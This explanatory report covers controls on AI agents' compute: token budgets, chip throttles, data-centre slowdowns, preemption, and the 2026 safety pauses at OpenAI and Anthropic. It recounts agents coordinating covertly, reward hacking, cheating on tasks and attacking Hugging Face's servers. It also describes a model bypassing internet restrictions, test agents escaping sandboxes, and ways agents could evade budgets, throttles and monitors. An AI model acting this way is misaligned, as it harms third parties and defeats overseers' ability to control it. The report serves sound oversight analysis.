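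A provider may also report less use than it charges for, and Khan found several bug reports describing this. In Khan's simulation of 1,000 sessions, 666 went over budget when the provider reported half the true use. When it reported a fifth of it, all of them went over, by an average of 138%. Checking against the real bill after every three calls cut the average excess to 23%. Zhang warns that the counts in Agent libOS are not a record of what the provider will charge.

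A larger gap is that a token budget doesn't count the compute used by jobs the agent starts. Suppose the research agent on the 1,000-chip cluster has a token budget and permission to submit training jobs. It could use 300 tokens to start a week-long job on 64 chips, which would take 10,752 chip-hours. The operator needs to count those chip-hours against the agent's spending limit too, along with paid searches, rented servers and anything else it can order. Chen and colleagues limit some of this separately by allowing at most 400 tool calls per task and two minutes per call, but an agent can submit a week-long job to another machine in less than two minutes.

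An agent that obtains a password for another account can spend that account's money without using its own budget. The owner of the other account might notice, but the agent's operator would see nothing unusual. Spending caps set by the provider are harder to avoid because they apply to every program that uses the account. However, they usually cover a whole account or team rather than individual agents, so an operator with many agents needs both provider caps and a budget for each agent.

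Like the ceiling on chips, a budget does little to prevent harm that takes few tokens to cause. An agent might delete a database with a 50-token command, or send 200 fraudulent emails with 100,000 tokens. No budget large enough for useful work would prevent either, so low token use is poor evidence that an agent is behaving well. In Agent libOS, Zhang requires an action to have permission as well as enough budget, and having the budget never counts as permission.

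## Slowing chips and data centres

A token budget works only if every model call passes through the software that counts tokens. An operator can also slow a job at the chip, whatever software the job uses. On current chips, the operator can cap the power or lower the clock speed. Researchers at Princeton University have designed finer controls for future chips.

### Power caps and clock speeds

A chip's clock sets how many steps its circuits take each second. A power cap sets a maximum in watts, and the chip's driver software slows the clock if the chip would otherwise exceed it. *GreenLLM* (2025) gives the standard formula for how power P depends on the supply voltage V and the clock frequency f:

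P ∝ V²f

A chip can run on a lower voltage at a slower clock speed, so its power falls roughly with the cube of the clock speed. A chip that followed this rule exactly would use about half as much power at 80% of its full clock speed. Real chips save less, because some of their parts draw the same power at any clock speed.

Operators mostly use these controls to save energy without losing much speed. In one test that *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) cites, power caps cut a model's energy use by 22 to 24% and its performance by only 5 to 8%. A safety throttle, by contrast, is meant to slow a model sharply, and a power cap may not do that.

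Whether slowing a chip's calculations also slows the model depends on the stage of the model's work. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. The chip handles many tokens in parallel and uses each parameter it fetches from memory many times, so its calculating speed is the limit. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for each token, so it spends most of this stage waiting for memory.

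Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, tested power caps from 280 to 700 watts on an H200, a chip that can draw up to 700. They ran models with about 4 billion parameters. When the chip generated 1,000 tokens for a single request, it drew only 150 to 215 watts, which is below even the lowest cap, and speed varied by less than 2%. The 280-watt cap mattered only when the chip generated long answers to many requests at once, cutting speed by up to 44%.

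Lowering the clock directly did little to slow decode either. At 780 MHz, down from 1,980, most of the models lost about 1% of their speed or less on 1,000-token answers and used roughly a quarter less energy. A clock limit like this therefore doesn't help an operator who wants to slow an agent. An operator who sets a 280-watt cap and sees the chip stay below it might also wrongly conclude that the agent has slowed down. Measuring tokens per second would avoid that mistake.

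The models were small and the chip was idle more than half the time in these tests, so a larger model on a busier server may react more strongly. Both controls are also ordinary settings in Nvidia's management software, so an agent with administrator rights on the machine might be able to change them back.

### Throttles inside the chip

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes controls that no program on the machine can access. They would slow a chip by degrees when an operator suspects a model but isn't sure enough to shut it down. The signal to slow down could come from a trusted authority, and the chip would verify it cryptographically.

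The controls restrict the chip's memory system. The A100, the Nvidia chip in the study, keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that all its processing cores share. The chip therefore uses its larger, slower main memory less often. Each core also has some fast memory of its own. The table shows how much speed a model loses when the chip has one-eighth of the usual amount of a resource, or when the cache takes eight times as long to respond.

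| Throttle | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Cycles to settle | Added flip-flops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Less cache space for new data | 80% | 3% | about 80,000 | 5,120 |
| A delay before each cache request | 3% | 80% | no clear figure | 10,680 |
| Fewer responses from the cache | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 | 10,400 |
| Fewer simultaneous reads of a core's own memory | 63% | 17% | about 5,000 | none |

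A smaller cache mainly slows prefill, which keeps reusing the same data. With less room, the chip discards data it will soon need and has to fetch it again from main memory. Decode reuses much less data, so it slows only a little. A slower cache mainly affects decode, because the chip has few other calculations to do while it waits for data. During prefill, it has enough other calculations to keep working while it waits.

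An agent's model calls include both prefill and decode, so an operator may need two throttles. Suppose a call spends 10 seconds on prefill and 30 on decode. Shrinking the cache alone lengthens the call from 40 seconds to about 80, and adding cache delay alone lengthens it to about 160. With both, the call takes about 200 seconds, a fifth of the original speed.

The best throttle also depends on how busy the server is. When it handles many requests at once, decode starts to resemble prefill, so the added delay loses its effect and the other three throttles become more effective. In the simulations, this happened when the chip processed somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens together.

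Combining throttles on a single stage often slows it less than their separate effects would suggest. If two throttles each halve the speed and their effects are independent, together they leave a quarter of it. Most pairs left more speed than independent effects would predict, because both throttles slowed the same step. A few pairs left less. For example, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect on prefill.

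A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, and Ma and Forzani consider 10,000 of them a negligible addition to a GPU. The throttles also act quickly. On a chip running at 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a unit error, but even that would be fast enough for a job that lasts minutes.

All the speed figures come from a simulator, and the design still has to be tried in a real chip. The A100 dates from 2020, and Ma and Forzani expect newer chips to behave similarly, though the size of each effect may differ. They simulated the main calculations of three models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B) and added up the times, which doesn't show how a live service spread over many chips would respond. The study covers only inference, so the effect on training is unknown.

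They also didn't test whether an agent could get around the throttle. The design assumes that software can't reach the controls and that the signal to slow down arrives safely. They argue that an agent could gain little by rewriting its code for the slower chip, because the code they simulated already adapts to what the chip has available. However, an agent could make up for the slowdown by obtaining more chips. If its task divides easily, five chips at a fifth of their normal speed do as much work as one at full speed. The operator therefore also needs to limit how many chips the agent can use.

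### Slowing a whole data centre

Operators have slowed AI clusters on request to help the electricity grid. Emerald AI, which sells software for this, ran a trial in Phoenix in May 2025 with Nvidia, Oracle and local utilities. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cluster of 256 A100s used 25% less power for three hours during peak demand.

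The trial sorted jobs into tiers. "Flex 0" jobs, such as live customer services, kept their full speed. Jobs in the other three tiers could lose up to 10, 25 or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. To reach the target, the software capped power, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its tier allowed. Average speed was highest when the software spread power caps across the flexible jobs, and the fewest jobs were affected when it paused the most flexible ones first.

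A later trial in London used 96 newer chips, and some requests to cut power came without warning. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it sustained cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours, while top-priority jobs kept nearly all their speed. The workloads it lists are training and batch jobs, not live services. Emerald AI employees led both papers, so independent tests would be more convincing.

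This result is useful for safety because it shows that software can slow selected jobs on a busy cluster in under a minute without stopping the rest. But the software selected jobs by how much delay their users would accept, so a dangerous agent in the Flex 0 tier would have kept running at full speed. The operator would need a separate label for suspicious jobs, and that label would have to override the tier.

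A throttle can fail to slow work that software is able to move elsewhere. In another of Emerald AI's tests, Williams and colleagues limited the power of 80 chips in Virginia while an identical cluster ran in Chicago. Software that balances traffic between the two detected the slower responses and sent some requests to Chicago, which used more power as a result. This suits a utility that needs to reduce demand in Virginia, but an operator trying to slow an agent would have to stop the balancing software from moving the agent's requests.

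Texas Senate Bill 6 requires some large electricity users to be ready for power cuts. It took effect on 20 June 2025, according to Balch's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires utilities to have a way to reduce power to most customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 2025. Utilities would use it when the grid is so short of power that they are cutting customers off. They must install any necessary equipment before connecting the customer.

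In an emergency, the grid operator can also order new or expanded sites that would use more than 75 megawatts to run their backup generators or use less grid power, if those generators can supply at least half the site's demand. The law creates a scheme that pays users of at least 75 megawatts to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

A data centre with enough backup power could obey an emergency order by starting its generators, without slowing any jobs. That fits the act's purposes, which include protecting households from outages, according to a committee analysis from the Texas Legislature. The act applies to factories as well as data centres and doesn't mention AI.

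Cutting power to many data centres at once could also endanger the grid. In July 2026 Texas's regulator adopted rules meant to prevent cascading outages by keeping data centres connected during disturbances (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). A government that wanted to shut down several large sites for safety reasons would probably have to coordinate with the grid operator.

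AI companies have their own reason to make data centres' power use flexible, which is to connect them to the grid sooner. This is one of the main aims of an alliance launched by Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). The alliance began in September 2026, and Anthropic joined it (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back*). If the alliance succeeds, companies will have better tools for slowing jobs, but also more computing power.

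### Does slowing a job make it safer?

Ma and Forzani argue that slowing a dangerous model "buys time for investigation". The amount of time is easy to calculate. If a job has r hours of work left and the operator cuts its speed by a fraction c, the extra time is:

delay = r × c / (1 − c)

Cutting processing speed by 80% makes one hour of work take five, which gives a reviewer four more hours. A 25% cut gives only 20 more minutes. Acting late also loses most of the benefit, since even an 80% cut adds only 20 minutes to a job with five minutes left.

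Suppose a monitor flags an agent at 2 a.m., when it has an hour of work left, and nobody can review it until 5. At full speed the agent would finish at 3. Cutting its speed by 80% would delay the finish to 7, so the reviewer would arrive two hours before the end, though the agent would already have done 60% of the remaining work. The throttle helps if the harm comes at the end, for instance when the agent publishes what it has collected, but it helps less if each step does damage.

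Slowing an agent also helps a monitor that can't keep up with it. If the agent writes 50 tokens a second and the monitor reads 20, the unread text grows by 30 tokens every second. Cutting the agent's speed by 80% brings it down to 10 tokens a second, so the monitor can clear the backlog. This works only if the monitor runs on other chips, since throttling a shared chip would slow the monitor too. Slowing an agent that is looking for a security flaw also gives engineers more time to fix it.

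A throttled model has the same parameters and can eventually produce the same output. Ma and Forzani define capability as a combination of quality and speed, so they count a slower model as less capable. Their experiments measured speed but did not test whether slowing a model reduces risk. They also suggest that throttling could force a switch to a weaker model, but an operator can make that switch without throttling.

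If nobody investigates, slowing a model only postpones the harm. Slowing also makes little difference to short actions. For a model that generates 50 tokens a second, an 80% cut in speed would add only four seconds to the time it takes to write a 50-token command that deletes a database. A person who asks a model for help with a weapon may be willing to wait five times as long for the answer.

Agents that spend most of their time waiting for other programs are also hard to slow. Suppose an hour-long session includes six minutes of model work and 54 minutes of waiting for tools on other machines. An 80% cut in speed stretches the six minutes to 30, so the session lasts 84 minutes, rather than the five hours it would take if the whole hour were model work. To slow such an agent substantially, the operator would have to limit its tools.

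Pausing the agent would usually be better for an investigation than throttling it. A pause gives the reviewer as long as they need, and the agent can't act in the meantime. A throttled agent keeps its access and may notice that something has changed. Throttling makes more sense when a pause would cause damage, or when the operator wants to watch what the agent does next. A customer service may gain little from being throttled instead of paused, because its answers could arrive too late to be useful.

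A throttle can also slow other jobs on the same chip. In the Princeton simulations, six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing lost much less speed than the language models did, with one exception. But the throttles slow language models whether or not they are suspicious. The three cache throttles affect the whole chip, and a server commonly processes requests from many customers together. If the operator throttles a chip because one request in a batch of 32 comes from a suspicious agent, the other 31 requests slow down too. The operator could avoid this by first moving the agent to separate chips.

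Gang-scheduled training has a similar problem, since one chip running at a fifth of its normal speed can slow all 512 chips in the RL run. This makes the run easy to slow deliberately, but a false alarm on one chip would delay everyone who depends on the run.

Throttling also occupies chips that other jobs could use. A 64-chip job that takes five hours instead of one uses an extra 256 chip-hours, which would cost about $1,040 at the April price for Blackwell chips. Pausing the job and releasing its chips would avoid that cost.

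## Pausing and preempting running jobs

Pausing a job and releasing its chips saves money only if the job can resume later without losing much progress. That depends on how much warning the job gets and when it last saved a checkpoint.

### What happens when a job loses its chips

To preempt a job, the scheduler first sends it a signal to stop. The job then has a grace period to finish its current step and save a checkpoint. When the period ends, the scheduler kills anything still running and gives the chips to another job. The interrupted job goes back into the queue. Once enough chips are free, it restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats any work it had done since.

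The grace period has to be long enough for the job to save a checkpoint. Kubernetes, which runs programs on clusters, allows 30 seconds by default. If a job needs a minute to save its state, Kubernetes will kill it halfway through, and the job will have to restart from the previous checkpoint.

Some interruptions, such as chip failures, come without warning. Meta reported in 2024 that it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Long jobs therefore also save checkpoints at regular intervals. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after each interruption.

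The usual way to choose the interval is the Young–Daly rule, which John Young published in 1974 and John Daly refined in 2006. Let s be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the average time between interruptions, and T the interval between checkpoints. The share of time the job loses is about:

s/T + T/(2M)

The s/T is time spent saving. The T/(2M) is repeated work, because an interruption comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

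T = √(2sM)

If saving takes one minute and interruptions come every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The job then loses about 10.5% of its time, half to saving and half to repeated work. Saving every five minutes would raise the loss to 21%, and saving every hour to 18%.

Large training systems can lose less time by copying the job's state to ordinary memory, then writing it to disk while the job continues. If copying pauses the job for only five seconds, the best interval between checkpoints falls to about five and a half minutes and the share of computing time lost falls to 3%.

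With checkpoints every 19 minutes, the 512-chip RL run loses an average of 9.5 minutes of work per interruption, or 81 chip-hours. At the April price for Blackwell chips, that is about $330. An interruption just before a save loses twice as much. If the run then needs ten minutes to load its checkpoint and resume, that adds another 85 chip-hours, which more frequent checkpoints would not reduce.

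Interruptions that give the job enough warning to save shouldn't count towards M. If half of all interruptions give that much warning, unexpected ones come only every six hours, and the best interval rises to 27 minutes.

### From one calculation to a whole job

An operator can also interrupt only part of a job. A chip runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. Processing one request takes many kernels, one copy of a model handles many requests, and a job may use many copies.

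| What the operator interrupts | Typical time | What the job loses |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel | Microseconds to stop | One step, which the chip can repeat |
| A request | About 20 milliseconds to reach the next token | The model's stored work on the text so far, unless the system keeps it |
| A copy of a model | 3 to 4 seconds to bring it back | Little, if the system finishes or saves its requests |
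| A whole job | Seconds to minutes to pause and resume | Everything since the last checkpoint |

The kernel figure comes from REEF, a 2022 research system from Shanghai. It kills less urgent kernels and runs them again later, which is safe because most kernels used in inference give the same result when repeated. The request figure is a calculation for a model that generates 50 tokens a second. The figure for a copy of a model comes from ModelLess, and the one for whole jobs comes from Gao and colleagues. These times come from different machines and measure different things, so they can only be compared roughly.

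Canceling a single request frees chips quickly, but it doesn't stop an agent, which can send another. To stop the agent, the operator has to stop the whole job or refuse all its later requests. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI's Control Room takes the second approach and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds, although the job's own process may keep running.

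### How Runway takes its chips back

*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes preemption on the cluster at Runway, which trains video-generation models. Runway uses a system of quotas with borrowing, similar to DeepShare's. In one example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 chips but are using only 64, 24 and none. A shared pool can borrow the 64 idle chips for experiments and evaluations.

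When a team wants its chips back, the software suspends the pool's lowest-priority jobs first. Among jobs with equal priority, it starts with those that have been running for the shortest time, which is a sensible way to limit waste because they have less work to lose.

The team's own job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start running after preemption begins. This is because jobs in the pool use up their grace periods, the software that coordinates them takes time to shut down, and one preemption can set off others when the pool has borrowed heavily. If 64 chips sat idle for 25 minutes, the company would waste about 27 chip-hours. The RL run on the invented cluster gets its chips only at night, so it would lose 25 minutes of every twelve hours, or about 3.5%.

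Runway accepts this drawback because, by its own figures, lending out idle chips increased the share of chips in use by more than 20 percentage points. The gain depends on researchers writing jobs that save their progress often and can restart. Kafonek and Dorsey describe this as partly a matter of culture, because people have to expect interruptions.

Some of Runway's rules would be dangerous if a safety team relied on them. A suspicious agent that had been running for a week would be among the last jobs at its priority level to lose its chips. Reducing a team's quota generally doesn't stop its running jobs until a new job needs the capacity, so an operator who cut an agent's quota to zero might think the agent had stopped when it was still working. The system also doesn't count some programs that use chips, such as debugging tools, so a safety team would need another way to find and stop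 those.

The 20 to 30 minutes is also a poor guide to how quickly a dangerous job would stop, because Kafonek and Dorsey don't separate the time the old job is still running from the time the chips are idle. Only the running time matters if the aim is to stop the old job.

### When the operator can't wait for a checkpoint

When another job needs chips, a scheduler can usually wait a minute for the running job to save a checkpoint. This delays the new job slightly but preserves almost all of the running job's work. If the operator thinks the running job is dangerous, though, stopping it immediately may matter more than saving its work.

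An ordinary training run can do little harm in the minute it takes to save its progress, but an agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 3,000 tokens of commands in that time. If the operator must either let the agent continue or lose $330 of computing, they should stop it at once.

The operator can often avoid this choice by cutting off the job's tools and network access first, then saving its state. This also preserves evidence of what the job was doing. Software outside the job should save the state, because a normal grace period lets the job run its own shutdown code, and an agent under suspicion may have written that code.

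The latest checkpoint may be the wrong place to restart after a safety stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a case from February, during RL training of its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic took these as signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task properly. It discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the training tasks.

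Anthropic could not have done this if it had kept only the latest few checkpoints. A run that saves every 19 minutes makes about 227 checkpoints in three days. Keeping them all would take a lot of storage, but keeping one every six hours would leave 12, and going back to one of those would lose at most six extra hours of work. The operator needs to decide how far back it might want to go before deleting any checkpoints.

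### Why agents are harder to pause

A checkpoint of an ordinary training run contains nearly everything needed to continue, such as the model's parameters and the run's place in the data. A checkpoint of an agent can restore the agent's memory but not the state of anything outside the cluster.

Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint at 2:00, pays a supplier at 2:05, and has its chips taken by the scheduler at 2:06. When it restarts from the checkpoint, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. If it was moving customer records between two databases, some records might be in both and others in neither. Any training job it started on another cluster keeps running, and any server it rented still has to be paid for.

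An operator needs to define a safe stopping state for an agent. Each of the agent's transactions should be either complete or reversed. Everything it started elsewhere should have stopped or have a person responsible for it. Its passwords should no longer work, and a record of its actions should be kept outside the agent so that it doesn't repeat them when it resumes.

Getting an agent into that state may take longer than stopping its model, and the agent shouldn't be in charge of the clean-up if the operator no longer trusts it. Preparing in advance is easier. Databases can group changes so that an interruption cancels all of them. The email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and each job the agent launches can have a lease that expires, stopping the job, unless trusted software renews it. An expired lease can cause harm if it stops a useful job, such as running a hospital's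 appointment system, so the operator needs to know which jobs are safe to stop automatically.

OpenAI has tried letting the user decide whether to resume a paused session. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed. OpenAI then built new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that looks at the whole session rather than one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. This works for mistakes the user would want to catch, but less well when the user wants the harmful result or just clicks "continue" to save time.

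When the monitor for Astra pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In the API, which developers use to build their own products, the task stops instead, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A developer whose agent was halfway through updating a database would then need another way to finish or reverse the update.

Resuming a paused system can cause damage, even when no agent is involved. OpenAI (2026) described an incident on 4 March in which a safety mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns chips to models. Other software kept adding changes to the queue, based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, the system carried out all the changes at once, which temporarily took several inference engines out of service. Customers had errors and delays for about 30 minutes. An operator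 who resumes many agents after a pause could face the same problem, and should check that the agents' queued actions still make sense before releasing those actions in small batches.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their research for safety reasons. This table is based on the companies' own accounts, including statements quoted in the press.

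| Pause | What stopped | What carried on | What the restart required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research inference with frontier models that could run code or use tools with internet access | Inference without those tools, and customer services | Stronger isolation and a separate review of each workload |
| OpenAI, two weeks | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Other research and training, and customer products | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
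| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| Anthropic, several weeks | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | RL in other environments | A monitor that can block actions, plus manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A fix for the fault, attacks by test agents, and blocked internet access |

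After the July incident, OpenAI soon restored a restricted way for models to run code, then reviewed the stopped workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first. On 18 August, many jobs that involved Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting. Reviewing jobs individually is slow, but it lets harmless work resume before the most dangerous job is cleared.

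Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI development for safety reasons, which it had never done before. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

It is unclear whether the largest RL run had already begun when OpenAI put it on hold. In August OpenAI described the run as "planned", but in September it said it had "restarted" the run. If the run had not begun, OpenAI had refused it admission, which is much easier than halting a running job because no work is lost and no state has to be restored. At the start of September, OpenAI still had some smaller experimental runs on hold.

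At Anthropic, the pause affected particular RL environments, the simulated settings where a model attempts its tasks. Before resuming, Anthropic built a classifier to detect models trying to escape their environment. It had already built one for evaluations, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The RL version needed changes because a model in training might otherwise learn to evade detection. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were waiting for manual review and others for a better classifier.

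Anthropic also stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It let the outside evaluations resume after asking the evaluators to commit to stricter practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the test system had no internet access. Evaluations are easier to delay than RL runs, but a long delay would leave the company knowing less about its new models.

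Anthropic had made a different kind of pause earlier in the year, when it froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month in April because it was creating new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including some that rewarded cheating, and put them back only after fixing them. A freeze like this doesn't have to leave chips idle, since researchers can keep training in environments that have passed the checks.

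That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused only the parts of their work that they couldn't trust, according to the LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. A partial pause disrupts less work than a full one, but it depends on the company knowing which parts are dangerous. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, and Anthropic admitted that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

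OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run failed to stop automatically, and that staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused other work on its most capable models until it had confirmed that the fault was fixed and had tested the system further. It decided never to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

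The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large RL run under the new requirements, so those requirements left at least one gap. The August pause may still have closed others.

Several news reports say that training resumed on 1 October. One of them, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal inference that day, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on the day of the incident, although OpenAI had earlier said that it stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards. The words "internal inference" suggest that customers could use the models throughout the pause.

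To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training. Fixing only the original fault would have left these other routes open, which is a good argument for requiring such tests before any restart.

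OpenAI set the conditions for restarting training and decided when it had met them. Outside evaluators had some access, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for flaws they found in a review earlier in the year. It also reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations may still have had to check systems and change passwords after OpenAI resumed training.

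## Detecting and stopping a runaway workload

OpenAI began its July pauses only after staff had connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, although some employees had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. To act sooner, an operator first has to decide what counts as a job going wrong.

### What counts as a runaway workload

A runaway workload is a job that keeps consuming compute or acting beyond what its owner authorised. The two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill by asking each other for clarification are an easy case, since no owner would have agreed to pay for that. But software can't determine what an owner would have agreed to, so in practice it has to compare the job with limits written beforehand.

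A slow job can look like a runaway one. Suppose a training run on 64 chips should have taken ten days and is still running on day 14. It uses 1,536 chip-hours a day, the same as a job stuck in a loop on 64 chips. If the model is still improving and the team has quota left, the run is only slow. The operator can distinguish the two by measuring progress, or by making every authorisation expire unless the team renews it. Expiry is cruder, but it also works for jobs whose progress is hard to measure.

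An agent can also run away while using little of its budget. For example, an agent given 100,000 tokens to summarise research papers might use 5,000 of them to search employees' private email. If it keeps searching, it is a runaway, even though it has used only 5% of its budget. If it instead opens one message and returns to the papers, it has broken a rule, but there is no longer anything to stop. The operator might still pause it, because it may do the same thing again.

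The definition is hardest to apply to groups of agents. Suppose 500 agents may each send 20 requests a minute to a database that can handle 5,000. If they all send that many, the database receives 10,000 a minute and fails, though no agent has exceeded its limit. If the agents all work for one principal, the operator can treat them as one workload and limit the total. If each works for a different principal, nobody authorised the total, so the operator has to set a limit for the database itself and count anything above it as unauthorised.

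A person may also order an agent to attack someone. This is misuse rather than a runaway workload, because the agent is doing what its principal authorised, but the operator still needs to be able to stop it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran these tests without some of the safeguards it gives customers' models, so that it could see the models' full ability. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

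OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, obtained passwords for its live systems, and downloaded four private collections of code.

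Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

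The incident combined individual and joint misbehaviour. Agents from separate test runs pooled their computing power and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An operator that looked at each run's consumption separately could have missed this coordination. One agent hesitated over an action it thought was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. That approval was not valid under the definition because the second agent wasn't the principal. Other agents refused to take part.

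OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date | What people or software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
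| 4–5 July | A shared service failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found that an intruder had administrator access | Took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to connect its agents with the breach | Stopped the ExploitGym runs, then blocked the evaluation |
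| 23–29 July | Staff found another version of the experimental model still in use | Shut down the model's known workloads by 23 July and the remaining version on 29 July |

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, not because anyone at OpenAI recognised it and stopped it. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. A fixed time limit on each run seems an unlikely cause, because two batches of agents that had started at different times stopped together.

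On 27 June, the security software raised an alert and staff found its source, but they let the run continue, so a faster way to stop jobs would have made no difference. They may have been less alarmed because the evaluation asked agents to break into software, which made some suspicious activity normal. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs during this period and failed to act on others.

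The account of who noticed what comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June, but says nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later and that OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material that they had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's figures for the attack are therefore better supported than the account of the missed warnings, though OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings that make it look worse.

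### OpenAI's monitoring procedure

OpenAI's software already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. The wider monitoring the company introduced in August covers tests of this kind.

In OpenAI's new procedure, small detection programs called classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system identifying a concern. For the most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the job.

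Under this last rule of the August procedure, staff who are unsure need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* calls the pause a requirement, but OpenAI's own phrase is "expected to pause". In August, the company was still working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

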